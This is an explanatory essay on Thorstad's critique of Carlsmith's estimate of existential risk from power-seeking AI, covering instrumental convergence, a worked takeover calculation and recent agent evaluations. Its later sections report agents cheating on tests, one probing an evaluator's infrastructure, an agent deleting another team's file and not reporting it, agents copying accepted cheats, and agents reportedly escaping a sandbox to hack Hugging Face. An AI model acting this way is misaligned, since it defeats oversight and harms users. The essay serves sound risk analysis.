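# David Thorstad's critique of Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

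## Carlsmith's six premises and the numbers Thorstad gave them

Power-seeking AI means AI systems that would try to gain and keep power over humans because power helps them reach their objectives. The worry is that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split this worry into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a chance of about 5% by 2070. David Thorstad, who reviewed the draft, gave the same premises his own probabilities and got 0.00002%, or about one in 4.5 million.

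Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and wrote the report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI. The hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical introduced Thorstad in a 2025 episode, *David Thorstad*, as an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism.

### APS systems

Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems, his term for AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

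A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model can predict with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or holding power over people. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off, and whether it uses that knowledge in its planning.

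AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner on this definition, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that only writes out a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner either, because it isn't choosing its words to advance an objective.

Carlsmith says he errs on the side of including weaker systems, even some that might not be very threatening in large numbers. He does not require superintelligence, or even human-level ability in every area. He also does not assume that an APS system maximizes a utility function (a single score for how good each outcome is), or that its objectives are simple, long-term or constant.

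### The six premises

The short names below come from the table in which Carlsmith later collected his reviewers' figures. By 2070:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways in the situations they actually meet than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
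4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until, in aggregate, it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises hold. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment is therefore the chance he gives that AI systems go on to disempower humanity, assuming that APS systems exist, that people badly want them, that safe ones are much harder to make than dangerous but tempting ones, and that the dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not his overall probability that AI disempowers humanity by 2070. The six probabilities can be multiplied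 together because they are conditional in this way.

The third premise is the easiest to misread, because it makes a comparison. Alignment (getting a system's objectives to be the ones its designers intended) could be hard in absolute terms, and the premise would still be false if testing exposed misaligned systems and nobody wanted to deploy them. A developer also needs the system to behave well only on the inputs it will actually receive, not on every conceivable input.

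The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 is meant to mark a disaster too serious to ignore. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas. But it is far below the roughly $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States, by one estimate he cites, and damage that meets premise 4 might still fall far short of premise 5.

Carlsmith briefly explains each number. He bases the 65% for Timelines on his own forecast, informed by other Open Philanthropy research and by expert opinion, and invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives 80% to Incentives because planning and strategic awareness look useful for so many tasks; the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized systems turn out to be enough. He is torn on Alignment difficulty. He expects full alignment to be very hard, but thinks that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might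 help a lot, and he isn't sure how often a misaligned system would manage to look safe. He reaches 65% for High-impact failures by weighing the likelihood of early warnings against his pessimism about international coordination. His 40% for Disempowerment allows for the possibility that the world organizes an effective response after a very damaging failure. He says he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for Catastrophe.

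### From the 2021 draft to the 2026 paper

Carlsmith made the draft public in April 2021, announcing it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He described it as part of an Open Philanthropy project called "Worldview Investigations" but said the views were his own, rough and unstable. Open Philanthropy then asked for outside reviews. Carlsmith published these, including Thorstad's, on 16 December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) presented more reviews from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited 21 of them.

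By then Carlsmith had revised his total to above 10%, in a note he added to the report in May 2022. A preprint followed in June. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so a premise-by-premise comparison has to use the numbers from 2021.

Thorstad returned to the subject on his blog. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) announced in December 2022 that he would write about views and practices he disliked in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. He knew the movement from working at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and consulting for Open Philanthropy, and he wrote that he took it seriously. His series "Exaggerating the risks" aims to show that leading estimates of existential risk are too high. In the discussion under the blog's announcement, he promised to explain why his number for AI was so far below Carlsmith's.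 The series began with climate change, took up Carlsmith's estimate in Parts 6 to 8, in 2023, and then moved on to biological risks; Thorstad (2023) lists the sequence in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. An academic paper on the same argument followed in June 2026.

### The two sets of numbers

The last column of the table shows Carlsmith's figure divided by Thorstad's. A value below 1 means Thorstad was more pessimistic than Carlsmith.

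| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.00002% | about 233,000 |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. Thorstad's is 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00000022. Carlsmith's total is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. With Carlsmith's updated total of more than 10%, the factor rises above 450,000.

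Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad's number is lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of 400 for Alignment difficulty and 80 for Disempowerment, which together make a factor of 32,000. Incentives and High-impact failures together add another factor of about 9, while Timelines and Catastrophe narrow the gap very slightly. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty and kept his other numbers, his total would rise from 0.00002% to about 0.009%. If he also accepted Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, it would reach about 0.7%, or one in 140. His estimate would still be a seventh of Carlsmith's, but forecasters ordinarily disagree by that much.

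Thorstad's 0.1% means that even if APS systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them, he sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that safe ones will be much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look good enough to deploy. His 0.5% is arguably bolder. Even if misaligned systems have already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, he sees only a 1 in 200 chance that humanity will be permanently disempowered.

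In the first row, Thorstad gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, so fast progress in AI does not by itself count against his estimate. If we set Timelines to 100% for both men, Carlsmith's total rises to about 8% and Thorstad's to about one in 3.4 million, which slightly widens the gap between them.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Thorstad's figure is far outside even the widest of these ranges, so the imprecision Carlsmith admits to can't explain the gap between their estimates.

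### Where the other reviewers stood

Most of the other reviewers gave estimates much closer to Carlsmith's than Thorstad did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest in the table that accompanies Carlsmith's collection, above 77%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the chance was at least 5% and called that number "much too low". Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, Lifland 30%, Levinstein 12% and Neel Nanda 9%. The rest were below Carlsmith's 5%. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave 3.5%, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer 2% each, Leopold Aschenbrenner 0.5%, Ben Garfinkel 0.4%, and an anonymous academic computer scientist less than 0.001%. The median of the twelve estimates, including Thorstad's, is a little under 3%.

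The computer scientist's figure was also at the low end, but it is only an upper bound, so we can't tell whether it was lower than Thorstad's. The computer scientist also put Disempowerment far below 1%. On Alignment difficulty, Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, and the next lowest, Garfinkel's 15%, was 150 times higher.

Three of the other low estimates depend heavily on long timelines. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. If we assume that the systems do arrive, their remaining figures give totals of about 17% for Wallace (who left Catastrophe blank), about 2% for Aschenbrenner and a bit over 1% for Garfinkel. Thorstad's low estimate instead comes almost entirely from optimism about what the systems would be like and what they could do to us.

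Under the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, on a forum where many readers take AI risk very seriously, one commenter reported guffawing at the 0.00002% and told the reviewers to train their calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities has to assign some, but found several of the table's numbers "pretty ridiculous". Garfinkel wrote there that he was a little surprised by how small his own total was, which raises the question of whether multiplying many premises drags an estimate down. A tiny product is not evidence of a mistake, though, so Thorstad has to defend the 0.1% and the 0.5% that went into it.

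Carlsmith's table also briefly summarizes each reviewer's objections. Thorstad had asked for more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument needs. He also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals, including power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. The doubt about permanence corresponds to his 0.5% estimate. His objection about instrumental convergence became the center of his later work, where he makes a different kind of claim from his 2021 estimate. Thorstad has explained that when he calls an argument inconclusive, he means to leave readers to decide how badly it fares and what probability follows.

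Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accordingly restates all six premises without the conditioning, renames the fourth "Power-Seeking", and challenges the support for that premise and for Alignment difficulty. The conditioning probably explains why he contests the fourth premise even though it accounted for a factor of only about two in 2021. Anyone who judges that premise in Carlsmith's form has already granted, for the sake of argument, that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones, and 30% is not a strange figure after that concession. Without the conditioning, a doubt about whether AI systems would seek power counts against both premises. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence, and that the leading defenses of that thesis don't establish it in a form strong enough to support them. He allows that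 the defenses he examines may not represent every such argument.

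## Would AI systems seek power because power is useful?

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that AI systems would by default seek power because it is useful, at least if their objectives had gone wrong. Thorstad agrees that power would be useful to such systems, but denies that anyone has shown they would therefore seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity.

### The argument in Carlsmith's report

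In section 4.2 of his report, Carlsmith argued that if an APS system misbehaves on some inputs because of problems with its objectives, we should expect it to seek power on some inputs in ways its designers didn't intend. His reason was instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually be better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off.

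Strategic awareness matters because a system can't plan around an advantage it can't foresee. Ben Garfinkel gave an example in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form Carlsmith's reviewers filled in. He wrote that it may be hard to build a sophisticated autonomous weapon that predicts the most relevant results of its actions but can't predict that killing its overseer would keep it from being shut down. Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel's summary of the argument was basically what he had meant.

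The conclusion of section 4.2 is weaker than it sounds because it covers only "some inputs", while alignment difficulty concerns the inputs that systems will actually receive. A system would fit the description even if it seized power only when given the passwords to every bank on Earth, an input it will never receive.

Carlsmith took up those inputs in section 4.3, where he discussed how developers could try to control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. Controlling each could help. A system whose objectives concern only the next few minutes has little use for power that takes years to build up, and a weak system has good reason to cooperate with humans and accept what they give it. But each approach also has problems. For instance, a time horizon short enough to be safe for one system may be too long for a system that works much faster.

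### Goal realization, goal pursuit and catastrophic goal pursuit

Thorstad starts from a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012. Bostrom wrote that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects to the word "implying". He separates what comes before it from what comes after, and then adds a third claim:

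1. Goal realization: there are things, such as power, that would make a wide range of agents more likely to achieve their goals.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful for getting what one wants. In his 2023 posts on Carlsmith, part of the series *Exaggerating the risks*, he called this "a nearly trivial claim", true of "humans, superhumans, toddlers, and toads". (The wording comes from passages that a LessWrong commenter later quoted.) A toad with power over humanity would be better able to get what toads want, but nobody concludes from this that toads are disposed to seek such power.

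Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, since it has more than one goal and won't sacrifice all the others for one of them. He gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them, even for a very large gain.

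The third claim is stronger still, since it concerns how much power agents would seek. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to most people finding world domination unappealing, and not only to the poor odds of success. He argues that Carlsmith needs this third claim to get to Disempowerment and Catastrophe. An AI could seek power by hoarding a little extra computing time without ending human control of the future.

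In his 2023 posts, Thorstad accused Carlsmith of arguing mainly for the first claim when he needed something like the third. Thorstad wrote that "so far we have literally not seen an argument" that AI systems that would find power useful, and know it, are likely to seek enough of it to disempower everyone. He repeated the distinction in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and in the 2026 paper.

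Other philosophers had similar doubts. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis in a 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. He pointed out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take, even ignoring the chance of failing. Garfinkel, who was otherwise complimentary about Carlsmith's report, had told Open Philanthropy in his review that he found its discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He was also nervous about how heavily the report relied on the notion of an AI's "objectives".

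### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered the criticism most fully in 2024. That July, he published an essay on when AI systems would seek power in problematic ways. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that the 2021 report did not appear to discuss the benefits and drawbacks a misaligned AI would weigh before attempting a takeover. The commenter quoted Thorstad, Gallow and the writer Matthew Barnett, who had made the point earlier, and suggested that Carlsmith had come to agree with it.

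Carlsmith didn't think this was quite right, and he quoted section 4.3.3 of the report, "Controlling circumstances", which distinguishes between controlling a system's options and controlling its incentives. Using a computer without internet access removes some options for hacking. An AI that could lie, but expects to be caught and punished, still has the option but lacks the incentive. Carlsmith's example was a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. Carlsmith can hire him safely by paying him for the work, not giving him access to the company bank account, and relying on the law to make theft unattractive. But this arrangement depends on Bob's abilities, and it might fail without anyone noticing if he were better at hacking or avoiding detection.

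He also defended the link between planning and power-seeking. Most people have little reason to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low. But most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, people look unambitious largely because their abilities are close to those of their peers, laws and other people stand in their way, and many ways of getting power would violate their ethics. An AI that could get power easily would be in a different position.

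This is a good answer to Gallow, whose objection was about cost. It is less good against the bank robbery. Thorstad stipulated that he could get away with the robbery, so the money in his example is already cheap, and he still declines it because of what taking it would do to others. Picking up the check hurts nobody. To carry the point over to AI takeover, Carlsmith would need either an AI that doesn't much mind disempowering people or one that can find a way of doing it that its scruples fail to rule out. (He did add that human power-seeking seems plenty dangerous to him even with ethics and laws to restrain it.)

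Carlsmith then said he was "happy to acknowledge" that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report. He still thinks the step in section 4.2 is reasonable. But he said, as he had in his response to Thorstad's 2021 review, that predicting power-seeking on the inputs a system will actually receive requires a much broader judgment about how hard it is to control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. Section 4.3 was his attempt at that judgment, but he called it "more of a catalog of challenges than a direct argument". He doesn't think there is currently a very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking from AI systems that can't take over very easily. The case for expecting it rests mostly on the catalog, which becomes more worrying the easier takeover gets.

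The commenter withdrew the charge and apologized for mischaracterizing the report. Carlsmith had discussed an AI's incentives in 2021, and Thorstad's "literally not seen an argument" is too strong if it covers section 4.3 as well as 4.2. But the retraction doesn't affect Carlsmith's concession, which he did not withdraw. He also added a footnote to his essay crediting Thorstad, Gallow, Garfinkel and others with earlier versions of the criticism.

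### The argument recast

Carlsmith had already offered a replacement for the old argument in his July 2024 essay. He asked what must be true for an AI's takeover attempt to be rational by its own standards, and sorted the conditions into three groups.

The agential prerequisites are about how the system plans. It must be able to make plans and choose between them, this planning must produce its behavior in the case at hand, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include takeover. The goal-content prerequisites require the system to care about at least some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to take power and then use it. For example, a month-long takeover would not help an AI fetch coffee in the next five minutes. Finally, the incentives must favor takeover, so that the AI's best takeover plan is better than its best alternative,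 all things considered.

With these in hand, Carlsmith rebuilt what he sees as the classic argument of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

1. We will build AI systems that meet the agential and goal-content prerequisites.
2. Some of them will be able to take over the world very easily, by a very wide variety of methods.
3. Most such systems will see at least some extra value in having taken over, compared with the best alternative, leaving aside what they would have to do to get there.
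4. With so many methods available, they will find one that their inhibitions allow.
5. They are so likely to succeed that they needn't worry about failure.
6. So they will choose to take over.

Carlsmith stresses that nearly all of the argument depends on the second step. Steps 4 and 5 follow directly from it. If takeover is hard, or possible only through a few means such as lying to people or hacking data centers, then a fairly crude aversion to lying or hacking might be enough to prevent it.

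Carlsmith found other gaps too. He thinks the argument for long time horizons is hazy, since the tasks we want done rarely require an AI to care about the distant future. He also notes that step 3 doesn't strictly follow even from the first two. You might enjoy being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want the same kingdom after a nuclear war fought to win it. Or suppose you care about making one paperclip and about spending this week with your family. World domination would let you check the paperclip repeatedly, but you'd have to leave home for a month to get it, and you may well prefer to stay. Carlsmith's point here is very close to Thorstad's point that agents have several goals.

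In 2025 Carlsmith developed the framework in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wrote that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, as he had in earlier work. The new version covers any "rogue" bid for power, with takeover as the extreme case. He thinks AI companies are already trying to build systems that meet the first two sets of conditions, or come close, because a good artificial employee would meet them. He finds the argument about incentives "much less clear", even for superintelligent systems.

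He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50-50 chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how happy she is in her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she dreads being caught (failure aversion). We can predict very little about what she'll do just from knowing that the money would be useful to her.

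### A worked example

We can put the same four factors into a small calculation. Say that cooperating with humans is worth C to an AI, that having taken over is worth A, that the things it would have to do along the way cost it I, and that a failed attempt is worth F. If the chance of success is p, attempting takeover has the higher expected value when

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > C.

If success is worth more than failure even after subtracting the cost I, p must exceed (C − F) / (A − I − F). The table shows this break-even chance for four invented systems, with A set at 100.

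| Value of cooperating (C) | Cost of the path (I) | Break-even chance if failure is worth 0 | Break-even chance if failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 55% |
| 90 | 20 | never | never |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5% | about 61% |

All four systems would be better able to achieve their goals if they controlled the world, so goal realization holds for each. But when a takeover has a 50% chance of success and failure is worth 0, the two systems that value cooperation at 90 cooperate, and the two that value it at 10 attempt a takeover. If we make failure much worse for them, for example through better monitoring and a credible threat of shutdown, all four cooperate at the same odds.

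The third system is most like Thorstad in his bank example. It values cooperation at 90 and takeover at 80, even if takeover is certain to succeed.

If the systems become much more capable, their chance of success approaches 100%. If there are also enough different routes to power, I may shrink toward zero, because the AI can choose a route that its inhibitions don't cover. The condition then reduces to A > C. The third system would also attempt a takeover, even if cooperation were worth 99. Under these extreme conditions, the usefulness of power is almost a sufficient reason to seek it, which is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on how easy takeover would be.

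It still isn't quite sufficient, because A has to reflect everything the AI cares about. An AI that valued human self-government for its own sake might assign a value of 50 to a world under its own control, and then no chance of success would be high enough. Such an AI would hold back because it likes the result less, not because it can't find a loophole in a rule against lying or killing.

Small risks can also change the result of the comparison when the AI has little to gain. Carlsmith discusses a case of Bostrom's in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to make sure it has done so. If the AI is already 99.9% sure it has made a paperclip, and a failed takeover would mean losing it, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the case shows that Bostrom was imagining a takeover with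 almost no downside for the AI.

People who accept this way of setting up the choice still disagree about how large C is. Barnett has argued that an AI could get very rich by trading legally, and that its gain from takeover relative to compromise may shrink even as takeover gets easier. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay expected the value of cooperating to be close to zero because the AI's values would hardly overlap with ours. The same commenter doubted that the AI would have only two options, since one that we had maneuvered into behaving well might choose plans that look harmless but subtly shift things in its favor.

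### How much the concession gives Thorstad

Thorstad was right that AI systems won't necessarily seek power just because it is useful, and Carlsmith now agrees that his report has no direct argument showing that they will. For systems that can't take over easily, Carlsmith's probabilities for Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures therefore rest on his judgment of a long list of practical difficulties. Readers who were persuaded in 2021 because almost any goal seemed to lead to power-seeking should be less confident now.

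The concession doesn't support a probability anywhere near Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment difficulty. A list of unsolved problems can be a good reason to expect trouble even if no general principle connects them. To justify a probability that low, we'd need positive reasons to think that developers will solve the problems or that the problems won't matter. The bank robbery example provides such reasons only if AI systems will have scruples like Thorstad's.

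Carlsmith still accepts the argument for the most powerful systems. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI progress is extremely fast, the first superintelligent AI agent could take over more or less at will. He doesn't think this is inevitable, since other AI systems nearly as strong would already exist and could help guard against it. But then human safety would depend on those systems too. He expects that by default we will reach what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because our active efforts to restrict them succeed.

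Thorstad also arguably demands more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Carlsmith's premises require only that some of the systems people actually deploy seek power and that the effects add up to a catastrophe, not that a wide range of possible agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with AI systems that want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. He also describes many systems acting independently, with the combined result that humans lose control. Catastrophic goal pursuit can cover such cases if the "degree" of power-seeking is the total across all the agents. But on that reading, it matters much less that hardly anyone wants to rule the world, because no single AI would have to want that either.

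Looking at the systems people actually build can support Thorstad just as easily. Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with the observation that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no evidence that the cars a factory builds won't work. Similarly, even if most possible motivations favored seeking power, it wouldn't matter much if developers could reliably select ones that don't. Carlsmith calls it "a notably open empirical question" whether they can.

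## How badly misaligned would the systems have to be?

Thorstad asks in his academic papers whether anything besides the usefulness of power could show that a wide range of AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. In his 2026 paper, he examines two candidates, an informal argument that starts from misalignment and a family of mathematical results called power-seeking theorems.

### A slightly wrong goal is not enough

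The first premise of the argument from misalignment is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Thorstad says it wouldn't be surprising if AI agents were misaligned to some degree. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, because it would have a goal we don't want it to have. But a slight excess of enthusiasm for tea is no reason to overthrow humanity. For the second premise to be plausible, "misaligned" has to mean something much worse, and Thorstad offers two possible meanings:

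- Catastrophic underweighting: the agent sees some types of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than we would want it to.
- Rapid swamping: the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

An agent can have either problem without the other. Suppose we want an AI to score human disempowerment at minus one million. An AI that scores it at minus ten underweights it. Another AI might use the correct score but also give itself one point per paperclip, with no upper limit. It would accept our disempowerment in exchange for more than a million extra paperclips. Capping the total value of paperclips at 1,000 points would fix the second AI but not the first.

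The words "some types" make underweighting less far-fetched than it sounds. An AI could abhor a violent coup but see little wrong with humans gradually losing their say in every important decision.

Thorstad considers two ways in which training could produce bad goals. In reward misspecification, designers reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, engineers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the top of the red block when the system let go. The system learned to turn the red block on its end and let it fall. In goal misgeneralization, an agent does well in training but has learned a goal that makes it behave badly in other settings. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

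Thorstad accepts that both problems occur and that developers may fail to notice them, especially if a system has reason to hide its goals. He denies that anyone has shown these problems will grow into catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. Many known cases of misgeneralization involve very simple systems, and he thinks the range of likely errors narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

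### The cancer-cure exchange

Thorstad's main reason for optimism is that language models understand instructions and morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad can see how this might happen if engineers had to write the goal into the machine as a simple formula, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals that way.

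Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called "far from the best", to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it replied that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. Asked about a game with keys and chests, it also rejected hoarding keys, because the game gave points for opening chests.

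These answers are good evidence against one kind of disaster, in which an AI kills us because it takes an instruction literally without understanding what we meant. They are much weaker evidence against a disaster caused by an AI that knows what we meant and does something else. Thorstad had already separated moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024. He wrote that one could certainly argue that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation, but that somebody has to make the argument. It is fair to ask that of his opponents, but evidence that an AI understands morality still doesn't show that it is motivated to act morally.

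A single chat answer is also weak evidence of how a model would act. Thorstad described an atrocity and asked the model whether it would commit it, but the model had no task to finish and nothing to gain by saying yes. Models may also be able to explain why an act is wrong and still do it, as a fraudster can with fraud. Giving AI agents real work in which following a rule would keep them from succeeding, and observing what they do, would be more informative.

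### What agents do when a rule is in the way

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test of this kind in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). Five models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The task required hacking, but only within set limits, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor searched the records for actions outside the limits. All five models attempted to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

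In some runs, a model's written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. This is the gap between understanding and motivation that Thorstad's chat couldn't reveal. But when AISI later asked the models about their conduct, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks these answers may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding. If so, the models understand instructions less reliably than Thorstad supposes.

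One model went much further when AISI accidentally gave it a task that nobody could solve. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. The model sought access it hadn't been given because that would help with its task, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that it sought the access for anything beyond the task.

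AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and suspects that the details of training matter a great deal. This doesn't fit Thorstad's expectation that errors will shrink as capability increases, but it doesn't support the fear that they will grow either.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't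 report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra's low rate is encouraging for Thorstad, since it suggests that developers can make this behavior rare in a very capable model. But Flash's rate is almost 80 times Astra's, and a difference in understanding can't explain that, since presumably any of these models could explain why you shouldn't delete another team's file. Google also released Flash even though it cheated in most runs, so a badly behaved system can evidently still look good enough to deploy, as Carlsmith's Alignment difficulty premise requires. That premise also requires well-behaved systems to be much harder to build, and Astra's result counts against that, at least for conduct like deleting a file, which is far less serious than seizing power.

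Whether an AI agent behaves well may also depend on how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

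Thorstad would presumably still have scruples about robbing banks if he learned that a colleague had robbed one. These agents' scruples seem much less robust. Still, the agents were only trying to pass an automated check, and some may have taken the statement about visible tests as permission.

The most alarming case comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The report also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. That study bears most directly on Thorstad's challenge, because it suggests that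 a small fault can grow into a larger one. It is unclear how much larger, since misconduct can be more serious than cheating and still fall far short of catastrophe.

Collections of incidents show that such conduct also happens outside tests, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. The evaluation group METR had 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, all of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

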